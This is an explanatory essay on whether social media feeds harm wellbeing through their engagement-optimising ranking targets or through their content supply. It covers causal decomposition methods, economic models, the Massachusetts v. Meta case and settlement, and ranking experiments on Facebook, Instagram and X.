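# Separating the effects of optimisation targets and content supply on user wellbeing, in feeds and chatbots

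## How a feed is ranked and why the source of harm matters

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a platform such as Instagram, TikTok or X shows users when they open the app. Far more posts exist than anyone could read, so a ranking system (also called a recommender system) selects some and puts them in order. Critics have linked these systems to disordered eating, self-harm, lost sleep and compulsive use, and many researchers are now trying to establish whether feeds lower users' wellbeing and, if so, how.

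A feed might harm users because of its optimisation target, the quantity that engineers build the ranking system to maximise, such as predicted clicks, replies, watch time or return visits. The harm might instead come from the content supply, which is all the posts the system could show a given user at a given moment. Or the target may amplify a small harmful part of the supply, in which case either one alone might have done little damage. These possibilities are hard to separate because most data on feeds record only exposure, meaning what the user actually sees, which depends on the target, the supply and the user's own behaviour.

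The same question now arises for chatbots and companion apps, which developers can train on users' approval or on whether users come back. The system trained on that target also writes the content, so it is unclear whether the effects of the target and the content can be separated. Feeds are the easier case because people write the posts and separate software ranks them.

### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

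*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry practitioners, describes a typical ranking system in four stages. The platform first moderates, removing posts that break its rules. It then generates candidates, using a shallow computation that takes little computing power to search what may be billions of items and keep those that might interest the user. Next it scores the candidates and sorts them by score. Finally it re-ranks them, adjusting the order for secondary goals such as avoiding a run of posts from one source. The content supply is whatever survives moderation, and all the later stages are selection. This includes candidate generation, where X draws roughly half its candidates from accounts the user follows and half from posts that people with similar interests engaged with.

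The target does most of its work in the scoring. For each candidate, machine learning models estimate the probability that the user will take various actions. These actions (clicks, likes, replies, shares, time spent) go by the collective name of engagement. In April 2023 Twitter, as X was then called, predicted ten types of it, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*; among them were retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In the traditional design the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

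score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, such as a like, w₁ is the weight the company has given that action, and so on for all n actions.

Suppose a company is ranking two posts for a user's feed, a friend's holiday photos and a neighbour's furious complaint about parking. The user will probably like the photos without replying. They are less likely to like the complaint, but may well reply to it. A like has a fixed weight of 1, and the company is deciding whether to give a reply a weight of 1 or 10.

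| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score with reply weight 1 | Score with reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photos | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Parking complaint | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.30 |

The photos come first with the lower reply weight, but the complaint overtakes them as soon as the weight passes 2, even though the posts are the same. Suppose the reply weight stays at 10 but the neighbour instead posts a calm notice about parking, with the same probability of a like but only a 0.03 probability of a reply. The notice scores 0.40, and the photos return to the top. In this toy case the angry post leads the feed only when a reply-heavy target and an angry neighbour are both present, so it would be odd to ask which of the two was really responsible.

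Some companies replace the fixed sum with a neural network, which they train on past behaviour after assigning a value to each kind of action. Those values still define the target, but it is harder to identify. A platform can also predict how a user would answer a survey question, such as whether a post was worth their time, and give that answer a weight too. In practice, though, engagement dominates. According to company disclosures and press reports collected by Moehring and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram predict taps and watching, X scores posts on likes, reposts and replies, and TikTok's two key metrics are retention and time spent. Moehring and colleagues also point out that one app usually contains several ranking systems, such as those for the main feed, suggested accounts and advertisements, which may have different objectives. A study of "the Instagram algorithm" therefore has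 to specify which system it covers.

### Four causes that arrive together

Anyone who opens a feed is exposed to its optimisation target and its content supply together. They also encounter the interface and have access to the platform, and either of these could cause harm by itself.

The interface is the set of features that deliver the posts. *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, gives a fairly full list of them, drawn from the state's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook. Instagram enables about forty types of notification by default. Its main feed never ends, and its videos start automatically. "Stories" disappear after twenty-four hours, which the state argues exploits teenagers' fear of missing out. The state also alleges that Meta deliberately added a delay between the swipe that refreshes the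 feed and the arrival of new posts, to heighten anticipation as a slot machine does. Most of these features could operate under any optimisation target. For example, a feed that shows the newest posts first can also scroll endlessly.

Access means being able to use the platform at all. Time spent on it replaces sleep, homework or time with other people, whatever the content, but a teenager whose friends all organise their social lives there may lose something by leaving. Studies that pay people to deactivate their accounts remove the optimisation target, content supply, interface and access all at once.

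The type of harm only slightly narrows down its cause. Moehring and colleagues distinguish harmful content, such as bullying or inducements to self-harm, from harmful usage, such as compulsive scrolling that hurts the user even if no single post is objectionable. A user may see bullying because of the content supply or because the target rewards replies. Compulsive scrolling may result from the target or the interface, but a supply of excellent videos can also keep someone awake until three in the morning.

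A disagreement about "borderline" content shows why the causes are hard to separate. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts the closer the posts come to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content", and called this a natural pattern. Moehring and colleagues dispute that it is natural, arguing that ranking systems encourage creators to make posts that draw engagement and that the prominence of borderline posts is a design choice. Both sides may be partly right, since people may react to such posts under any ranking, but the company decides whether to reward that reaction. Zuckerberg's observation cannot settle the matter because it comes from a platform that was already ranking by predicted engagement.

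### Measures of wellbeing

Wellbeing here means how a person's life or mood is going, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. For life satisfaction, the broadest measure, they typically ask people to rate their life as a whole from 0 to 10. Longer versions combine answers to several statements.

Two clinical screening questionnaires are more specific. The GAD-7 measures anxiety with seven questions about the past two weeks, such as how often the person could not stop worrying. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 21. The PHQ-8 scores eight symptoms of depression the same way, for totals of 0 to 24. It leaves out the PHQ-9's question on thoughts of death or self-harm, which researchers running a remote survey may be unable to follow up safely. Clinicians commonly take a score of 10 or more on either scale as a sign that someone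 needs further assessment, but neither score is a diagnosis. Because the questions cover two weeks, GAD-7 scores collected three days after an experiment changes a feed would mostly reflect the period before the change.

To compare results across scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of the measure across people. If GAD-7 scores in a population have an SD of 5 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is half a point. If the scores are bell-shaped, that would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. One user would hardly notice the change, but across many millions of users it could push a lot of people over the threshold of 10.

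The meaning of an effect size in SDs depends on what was measured. Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected with the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The selected tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD. Here, the SD is the spread in ratings of tweets. An effect of 0.47 SD on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, would be far more alarming.

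Polarisation, engagement and wellbeing are different outcomes. Polarisation is how far apart political groups are, or how much they dislike one another. Someone can grow more hostile to the other party without sleeping any worse, or become depressed without changing their political opinions. In the Twitter study, tweets from the engagement ranking made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. They also left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but happier too. Earlier randomised experiments at Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that this kind of ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. A study that measured only one of these outcomes would give a poor idea of the others, and none of them is much help in predicting a PHQ-8 score a month later.

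### Remedies and liability

Separating the causes matters because each needs a different fix. If the harm comes from the content supply, the platform needs moderation, because changing the ranking weights does little for a user when most of the available posts on a subject are harmful. If it comes from the optimisation target, the platform needs to re-rank the feed. Moderators would struggle to fix this problem because each post may be innocuous and the harm may come from the posts' order and quantity. Harm from the interface calls for changes such as fewer notifications or no autoplay, and harm from access calls for less use.

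A single remedy may change both the optimisation target and the content supply. Several US state bills would let users switch to a chronological feed, which replaces the target by showing the newest posts first. But a chronological feed usually contains only accounts the user follows, so on a platform like X it also removes the half of the candidate posts that came from other accounts. Moehring and colleagues note that chronological feeds are also biased towards accounts that post constantly.

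In American law, whether a harm comes from content or from design can affect whether a platform is liable for damages. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops plaintiffs from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. Plaintiffs who blame the content supply therefore usually lose against the platform, which gives them a reason to blame its design instead. Massachusetts did this in its suit against Meta, and on April 10, 2026 the state's Supreme Judicial Court let the case proceed. The court held that Section 230 applies only if the company disseminated someone else's information and the alleged harm comes from the content of that information. Claims about notifications, endless scroll and autoplay do not meet the second condition. Neither do claims that Meta misled the public about safety, which rest on Meta's own statements. Because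 Meta had moved to dismiss, the court had to take the state's allegations as true, and it did not decide whether the features harm anyone.

The ranking target is hard to classify under this scheme. The court distinguished an earlier federal case, *M.P.*, in which the plaintiff objected to Facebook's content-sorting algorithm directing racist material to receptive users. Section 230 barred that claim because the plaintiff could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another. So the legal distinction between design and content does not match the causal distinction between target and supply. Even if an experiment held every post fixed, changed only the weights and proved that the target caused the harm, a plaintiff relying on it might still lose under the reasoning of *M.P.*

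In June 2026, Meta again asked the trial judge to dismiss the complaint, arguing that third-party content, rather than its own features, caused any harm to teenagers, according to Law360's *Meta Tries Again To End Mass. Instagram Addiction Case*. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Meta Platforms, Inc., et al., Applicants v. Massachusetts* (2026) shows that Meta also received an extension to August 10 to seek the Court's review. On August 26, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, admitting no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that about $5 billion of this depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap taking on similar obligations. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.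 Massachusetts will receive at least $366 million, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts to receive $366M in Meta settlement* (2026).

The settlement ends the attorneys general's claims against Meta but not those of individuals and school districts. In May, a Massachusetts judge also applied the reasoning from the earlier Massachusetts case to TikTok, as Bloomberg Government reported in *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts’ Addiction Claims* (2026).

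The settlement is only partly useful to researchers because it changes several things at once. Teenagers will get the option of a chronological feed, which changes the optimisation target. They will also get fewer notifications at night and hidden like counts, which change the interface, and a daily time limit with a night-time block, which restricts access. Endless scroll will remain. If teenagers' GAD-7 scores fall, comparing scores before and after the settlement will not show which change was responsible.

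## Defining the two effects before measuring them

To separate the effect of the target from the effect of the supply, we can write a user's wellbeing as Y(target, supply). This is the score the user would have on a given questionnaire on a fixed date if the platform ranked by that target and chose from that supply. The interface and access to the platform stay the same throughout.

The target effect is the change in Y when the target changes and the supply does not:

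target effect = Y(engagement, s) − Y(chronological, s)

Here s is the supply, which is the same in both terms. The supply effect is the reverse, with the same target t in both terms:

supply effect = Y(t, existing posts) − Y(t, filtered posts)

A chronological feed counts as a setting of the target because it still orders posts, even though it does not maximise anything. Both definitions are incomplete until the researcher chooses a value for s or t, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice.

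Each user experiences only one combination of optimisation target and content supply at a time, so researchers compare group averages. To hold the supply fixed, they need to know what content was available, but ordinary logs record only what users saw. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that platforms also log content they could have shown but did not, with its relative probability of appearing.

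The same paper is relevant to defining a supply effect. If angry posts are often about local news, a filter that removes anger also removes local news, and the measured effect includes both changes. A platform needs to know this combined effect when deciding whether to steer its algorithm, but the effect does not show that anger itself lowers anyone's mood.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose researchers could measure wellbeing under all four combinations of two ranking methods and two supplies of content. The numbers below are invented and show wellbeing in standard deviations, relative to a chronological feed with filtered posts.

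| | Filtered posts | Existing posts | Supply effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Engagement ranking | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Target effect | −0.02 | −0.10 | |

The target effect is −0.10 SD with existing posts but −0.02 SD with filtered posts, so two teams could report different effects for the same platform and both be right.

The two causes do −0.02 and −0.04 of damage separately, which adds up to −0.06, but together they do −0.14. The difference is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that appears only when both causes are present. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, a paper on epidemiology, gives the general formula, which here works out as:

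interaction = −0.14 − (−0.02) − (−0.04) + 0 = −0.08

More than half the harm in this example therefore comes from the two causes acting together. Replacing the engagement ranking would remove 0.10 of the 0.14, or 71%, and filtering the posts would remove 0.12, or 86%. These add up to 157% because either remedy eliminates the interaction, so it is counted twice. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes the same problem in epidemiology, where the fractions of a disease attributed to several exposures may total more than 100%.

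The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Suppose 10% of users score above the threshold on a depression questionnaire with neither cause present, 12% with only the first, 15% with only the second and 17% with both. In percentage points, the effects add up, so there is no interaction. In ratios, the first cause multiplies the risk by 1.2 and the second by 1.5. Without an interaction, both together would raise it to 18%, slightly more than the 17% in this example. Anyone who claims that a ranking "amplifies" harmful posts should specify the scale.

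### Dividing up the joint harm

Courts and journalists often want a single share for each cause. One way to calculate it is to change the causes one at a time and attribute the resulting drop in wellbeing to each, but the answer depends on the order. If we start from the chronological feed with filtered posts and switch the ranking first, the target accounts for −0.02 and supply for −0.12. If we change the posts first, the target accounts for −0.10 and supply for −0.04.

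Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, met this problem when attributing changes in business data, such as a retailer's stock levels, to several mechanisms. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, which averages over every possible order. Here there are two orders:

target share = (−0.02 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.06

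supply share = (−0.12 − 0.04) / 2 = −0.08

The shares add up to −0.14. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, causes that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, a cause that never changes the outcome gets zero, and when two outcomes are added together, each cause's share of the combined outcome is the sum of its shares of the two.

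The Shapley split is still a convention. With two causes, it gives each its separate effect plus half the interaction, but nothing about feeds makes an equal division correct. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative that follows the causal order. Posts exist before a system ranks them, so this method changes the supply first, attributing −0.04 to supply and −0.10 to the target. From the same four measurements, the target's share of the harm is 71% under this method and 43% under Shapley. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) present a version of the averaging method to economists as "simple but convenient", which seems a suitably modest claim.

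Anyone choosing a remedy doesn't need the split. A regulator who can change only the ranking needs the target effect with existing posts, which is 0.10. If the platform has already filtered its posts, the effect of the same change is 0.02. Readers can calculate both effects if a study reports all four averages, but not if it reports only the Shapley shares.

### How a target reaches wellbeing

The definitions leave open how a change in the target reaches a user's questionnaire score. There are at least four paths:

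- **Selection:** the ranking changes which posts the user sees.
- **Time:** the user stays for longer or shorter, displacing more or less of something else.
- **Follows:** the user discovers accounts through the feed and follows them, which changes later feeds.
- **Creators:** people learn what the ranking rewards and post more of it.

Selection is the easiest path to isolate. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) measures it on X as "algorithmic lift", the share of a type of post in the ranked For You feed minus its share in the chronological Following feed. If 6% of For You posts and 4% of Following posts are toxic, the lift is 2 percentage points. Lift measures exposure, not whether the extra posts upset anyone.

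Follows are harder to handle. Milli and colleagues point out that many studies ignore whom users choose to follow, even though angry posts may draw high engagement simply because people sought out angry accounts. Later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, though early research had blamed the site's recommendations. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one deals with this objection, because the user's follow list is the same in both. But the comparison misses some of the target's influence. If the user followed those angry accounts a year ago because the ranked feed showed them, their posts now appear in the chronological feed too, and that part of the effect cancels out.

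Randomising individual users captures the first three paths at most. Suppose a platform moves a random 1% of users to a chronological feed. Creators still get nearly all their audience from the other 99%, so they have little reason to change what they post. Any change they did make would reach both groups, so comparing the groups would not detect it. Many studies do not fully capture even the first three paths. Milli and colleagues asked participants about up to ten tweets from each feed, so their survey could not measure whether anyone stayed longer. A week-long experiment gives people little time to change whom they follow.

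Experiments that compare individuals can also miss effects that reach users through other users. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled what users see separately from whether they retweet it. They fitted the model to Italian Twitter activity from 2018 to 2022 and simulated a move to a chronological feed. When every user moved, the audiences of politicians and news outlets became less segregated in every month, a change that comparing individuals could not detect. The model takes the posts of those politicians and outlets as given, which rules out the creator path. Users in the model also cannot retweet an account they did not retweet the month before, which rules out most of the follow path. The model does not include wellbeing as an outcome.

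Once creators adapt, the supply is partly a result of the target. Let S(t) be the posts that people write after getting used to target t. The effect of changing the ranking for everyone is then:

total effect = Y(engagement, S(engagement)) − Y(chronological, S(chronological))

Suppose that, in the invented example, creators write the existing posts because of engagement ranking and would eventually write something like the filtered pool under a chronological feed. The total effect would be −0.14. An experiment on individual users would find only −0.10, because its chronological group would still read posts written for engagement ranking. If creators never adapted, the total effect would also be −0.10, so researchers could not tell the two cases apart from the experiment alone.

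*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a method by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for splitting such a total into parts. With the filtered pool as the reference, −0.02 is the target's direct effect, −0.04 comes from creators' changed posts alone, and −0.08 arises because the ranking both changes the posts and makes them more harmful. The target ultimately causes all of it, though a moderator could have prevented most of it by filtering.

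### Why an engagement target could harm anyone

An explanation based on the optimisation target needs a reason why engagement and wellbeing would diverge. If people always stayed longest with whatever did them most good, a feed that maximised time spent would also maximise wellbeing.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study users whose preferences are inconsistent. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest may finish the bowl while wishing the host would take it away, and a host who judges by behaviour will refill it. In their model, the platform's goal is to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

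The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and views posts one at a time. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, while that self is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

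A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self gains v − W per post, for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts. In the second, it has had enough but cannot leave until a post fails to hook the impulsive self. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs W. So for a user who visits at all:

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

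Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the platform can vary only p.

| Moreishness (p) | Average posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer as the user's benefit falls, until the user expects to lose by visiting and quits. A platform that maximises session length will settle at a moreishness of 0.8, where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length leaves the user with no gain whenever only moreishness varies.

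But moreish posts are often enjoyable too. If v rises with p, so that v = 3 + 2p, the user's benefit climbs from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero only at about 0.88, so some engagement-seeking would help this user. Engagement can also be misleading without any impulsive behaviour, when content takes longer to deliver less, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

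Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They call such content salad, as opposed to chips. Whether the target does harm therefore depends on the available content, which is another form of the interaction between target and supply.

To see this in the model, take two sources of posts with the same v, W and q as in the table. Science videos have a p of 0 and gossip videos a p of 0.75. A feed that mixes them equally at random has a p of 0.375 and gives the user a benefit of 3.4. A feed that maximises session length shows only gossip and gives a benefit of 1. If moderators remove the gossip, both feeds show only science and give a benefit of 4. So the target effect is −2.4 with gossip in the supply and zero without it.

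The model measures this benefit against the user's next-best activity. Nobody in it expects to lose by visiting, because the reflective self foresees when a visit would leave the user worse off and stays away. The model can therefore explain why a feed is worse than it could have been. It is harder to explain why some people feel better after quitting, because that requires users to misjudge how the platform affects them.

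*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) includes such users in its model. A "naive" share of users ignores the harm when choosing a platform, and the remaining "rational" users account for it. Platforms must choose between keeping the rational users and getting more time from the naive ones. If few users are rational, the dominant platform amplifies harmful content as much as it can. The same engagement-based business can therefore produce quite different feeds depending on who uses it.

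Banchio and colleagues build on *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024), which does not assume that users have a divided self. In this model, harmful content can lower a user's overall enjoyment while making each extra minute more worthwhile. For example, someone who finds an ugly argument in the comments may wish it were not there, but stay to see how it ends.

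The user chooses how much time, q, to spend (a different q from the one above), given h, the harmful share of content. The net benefit is u(q, h) − w(1 + a)q, where w is the cost of time and a is the quantity of advertising. For illustration, let u be (4 + h)q − q²/2 − 4h, let w(1 + a) be 2, and measure time in hours. With no harmful content, the user spends 2 hours and gets a net benefit of 2. With h at its maximum of 1, the user spends 3 hours and gets a net benefit of 0.5.

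A platform that sells advertising by the hour earns 50% more from the second feed, provided advertisers pay the same rate. A platform that charges a subscription earns less, because the most this user would pay has fallen from 2 to 0.5. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that subscriptions remove the incentive to show harmful content, except that a subscription service may still profit from it if users value a platform more when others spend more time there. Visible moderation is weak evidence that a platform's ranking is benign because, as they show in an appendix, an advertising-funded platform can profit from removing some harmful posts while displaying others.

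Both groups of economists assume that some content is harmful and engaging at once, and Banchio and colleagues define harmful content that way. How much of a real feed fits this description has to be measured. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) found in *Essays on Economics of Media* that hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by about 10%, which offers some support for the assumption.

### What the rival explanations predict

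If only the target mattered, engagement ranking would lower wellbeing by about the same amount whatever the supply. If only the supply mattered, harmful posts would do the same damage under any ranking. If engagement ranking amplifies harmful posts, as in the invented example, the two together do much more harm than either does alone.

| Test | Target explanation | Supply explanation | Amplification |
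|---|---|---|---|
| Replace engagement ranking, keep the posts | Wellbeing improves | Little change | Wellbeing improves |
| Filter the posts, keep engagement ranking | Little change | Wellbeing improves | Wellbeing improves |
| Filter the posts in a chronological feed | Little change | Same improvement as under engagement ranking | Smaller improvement than under engagement ranking |
| Ask users to rate posts from both feeds | Ranked posts rate worse | Both feeds rate equally badly | Ranked posts rate worse, mostly because of the posts a filter would remove |

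If re-ranking a feed improves wellbeing, the posts may still contribute to the harm, because re-ranking would also help if the ranking were amplifying the posts' effect. For the same reason, an improvement from filtering posts doesn't rule out a contribution from the ranking. Distinguishing amplification from explanations based on the ranking alone or the posts alone requires changing both in the same study.

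A re-ranking test works better if it changes the target without reference to harm, for example by lowering the weight on predicted replies. If engineers instead train a classifier to recognise harmful posts and push them to the bottom of the feed, few users will reach those posts, and the new ranking is in effect a filter. It could then improve wellbeing even if the supply explanation were entirely correct.

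Filtering has a similar complication because the ranking replaces whatever is removed. If a filter removes the most compelling gossip, a ranking that targets engagement will select the next most compelling content. If that makes people want to keep scrolling just as much, wellbeing will hardly change, as the target explanation predicts. In some cases a filter may find nothing to remove. In *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025), Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral candidate at Cornell, says that Instagram constantly showed her posts about food and exercise while she had an eating disorder. Each post was acceptable by itself, and she attributes the harm to recommending them all together.

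Surveys can test the models more directly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to spend on the platform and comparing this with how long they stayed. In their model the gap is p/(1 − p) posts, so a user who wanted to see two posts and saw five has a p of 0.75. They also suggest asking about satisfaction after each session. As sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if p is greater than q and eventually rises if q is greater. Real sessions are harder to interpret, since loneliness could cause both a long session and a low rating.

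Researchers still cannot identify the cause of a high p from one feed alone. The ranking may have picked out the few moreish posts in a mostly wholesome supply, or nearly everything available may have been moreish. To tell which, they would have to ask the same questions under a second ranking of the same posts and keep autoplay and similar features constant, because in the model autoplay raises p by making the reflective self less likely to regain control.

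Researchers need to check ratings of individual posts against mood or symptom questionnaires, because someone may sincerely want to see news of a war and feel worse after reading it. A feed that matches users' stated preferences could therefore still lower their wellbeing.

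## Comparing a platform's ranking with a chronological or random feed

The simplest way to estimate the target effect is to randomly assign some users to the platform's own ranking and others to a feed without it, then compare the groups' average scores. Random assignment matters because people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that people who chose it on X in 2023 were slightly older, more likely to have a college education and more frequent users. Their wellbeing might differ from other people's even with the same ranking.

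Researchers usually compare participants by the feed they were assigned, even if some switch back, because those who switch back are not a random group. Most of these experiments were designed to measure political effects, and covered wellbeing only as a side question or not at all.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment

The best-known experiment ran for about three months around the 2020 US presidential election. One group of users kept the default ranking and the other saw the newest posts first. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and 16 other academics worked on it with Meta researchers. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Guess's own school. Meta could reject a research question only for legal, privacy or feasibility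 reasons, and it could not censor the findings.

People with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram. They also liked, commented and reshared less. Some of the time went to other apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. This complicates any conclusion about wellbeing, because someone who leaves a chronological feed for TikTok may see more engagement-ranked content than before.

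On Facebook, the chronological feed cut the share of uncivil content by almost half but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Political content increased on both platforms. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what Facebook users saw, and sources from the other side of politics fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so a larger share came from sources in the middle.

None of this detectably changed how polarised people were, how much they knew about politics or whether they voted. The hypotheses Iyer lists concern polarisation, political knowledge and participation, not wellbeing. The study is good evidence that ranking affects use and exposure, but we can infer almost nothing about users' mood from its null results.

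Partway through the experiment, after the election, Facebook also made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group. The ranked feed may therefore have looked more trustworthy, relative to the chronological one, than it would have in an ordinary month. In the notation of the previous section, the target in Y(engagement, s) changed. Anyone running such a study needs a dated record of every change to the ranking, which outside researchers can rarely get.

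The null results on attitudes have several possible explanations. Three months may be too short. People in the chronological group also saw posts from friends who still had ranked feeds, so the ranking could still have influenced them indirectly. Milli and colleagues point out that the design cannot capture changes in what people post.

Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election* argues that stable attitudes are also hard to shift by temporarily changing one source of information. It compares the result with an internal Facebook study, which used a larger sample and found that large ranking changes had no effect on wellbeing. The researchers concluded that "we probably can't rely on summative sentiment surveys for future work". The surveys may have missed a real effect, or the ranking changes may have made little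 difference to how people felt. A null result alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a study needs evidence that its questionnaire would have detected an effect of a plausible size.

### Switching the ranking on as well as off

The Meta experiment only tested switching the ranking off for people who were used to having it on. Gauthier and colleagues also tested switching it on for people who were used to a chronological feed. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the team could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

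Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Within each group, some people switched to the other feed and the rest kept the one they had, so the effect of turning the ranking on can be examined separately from the effect of turning it off.

| Outcome, in SDs | Switching on (95% range) | Switching off (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
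| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | +0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |

The ranges for wellbeing, and for political views after switching off, come from working backwards from the published P values.

Switching the ranking on moved political views to the right, particularly on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off did not move them back. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the effect were symmetrical, switching the ranking off would have changed views by about −0.12 SD, which is well outside the range in the table.

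Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranking changes whom people follow. Participants who switched it on became 0.18 SD more likely to follow conservative activists. To isolate the effect of follows, the team used a browser extension to record what some participants would see in the chronological feed, whichever feed they were using. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher in the group that had switched the ranking on than in the group that had never switched. People who switched the ranking off showed no comparable change, because they kept following the same accounts.

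The same mechanism could hide an effect on wellbeing. Suppose a ranking lowers wellbeing by 0.02 SD through the posts it selects, and by another 0.08 SD through the accounts it leads people to follow. Someone who switches it on for long enough loses 0.10 SD. Someone who later switches it off regains only 0.02 SD, because the follow list stays the same. An experiment that only switches the ranking off would therefore measure a fifth of the harm, which is probably too small to detect with an ordinary sample.

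A null result from switching off the ranking shows that removing it does not help existing users within the period studied. This is useful to a regulator considering a chronological option, but it does not rule out that the ranking had an effect earlier.

Differences between the people in the two groups could instead explain the asymmetry. Those who had actively chosen a chronological feed might react more strongly to losing it. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on characteristics such as age, sex and education, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits such as a desire for control could still contribute. The study also provides little evidence about first contact with a ranked feed. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users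 towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that it covered only people who already used X often.

Neither wellbeing result is statistically significant. Switching the ranking off probably improved wellbeing by no more than about 0.03 SD. The result for switching it on is less precise, and is compatible with both no harm and a loss of 0.10 SD, which was the target effect in the invented example with existing posts. Wellbeing was measured with broad questions about life satisfaction, so someone could sleep badly or feel anxious after scrolling without rating their whole life any lower seven weeks later.

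Even this precision depended on asking participants about life satisfaction before the experiment as well as after it. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed. Simply comparing the two groups they were split into would give a standard error of about 0.058 SD. The published P value implies a standard error of about 0.035 SD, because the analysis adjusted for participants' earlier answers and other characteristics. Without that adjustment, the study would have needed more than twice as many participants for the same precision.

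### What else a chronological feed changes

A chronological feed can heavily favour frequent posters. If someone follows 100 accounts, of which 95 post once a day and five post 40 times a day, those five produce 200 of the day's 295 posts, or about two-thirds of the feed. A recent experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, included both a chronological control and a feed that downranked "super-posters", according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

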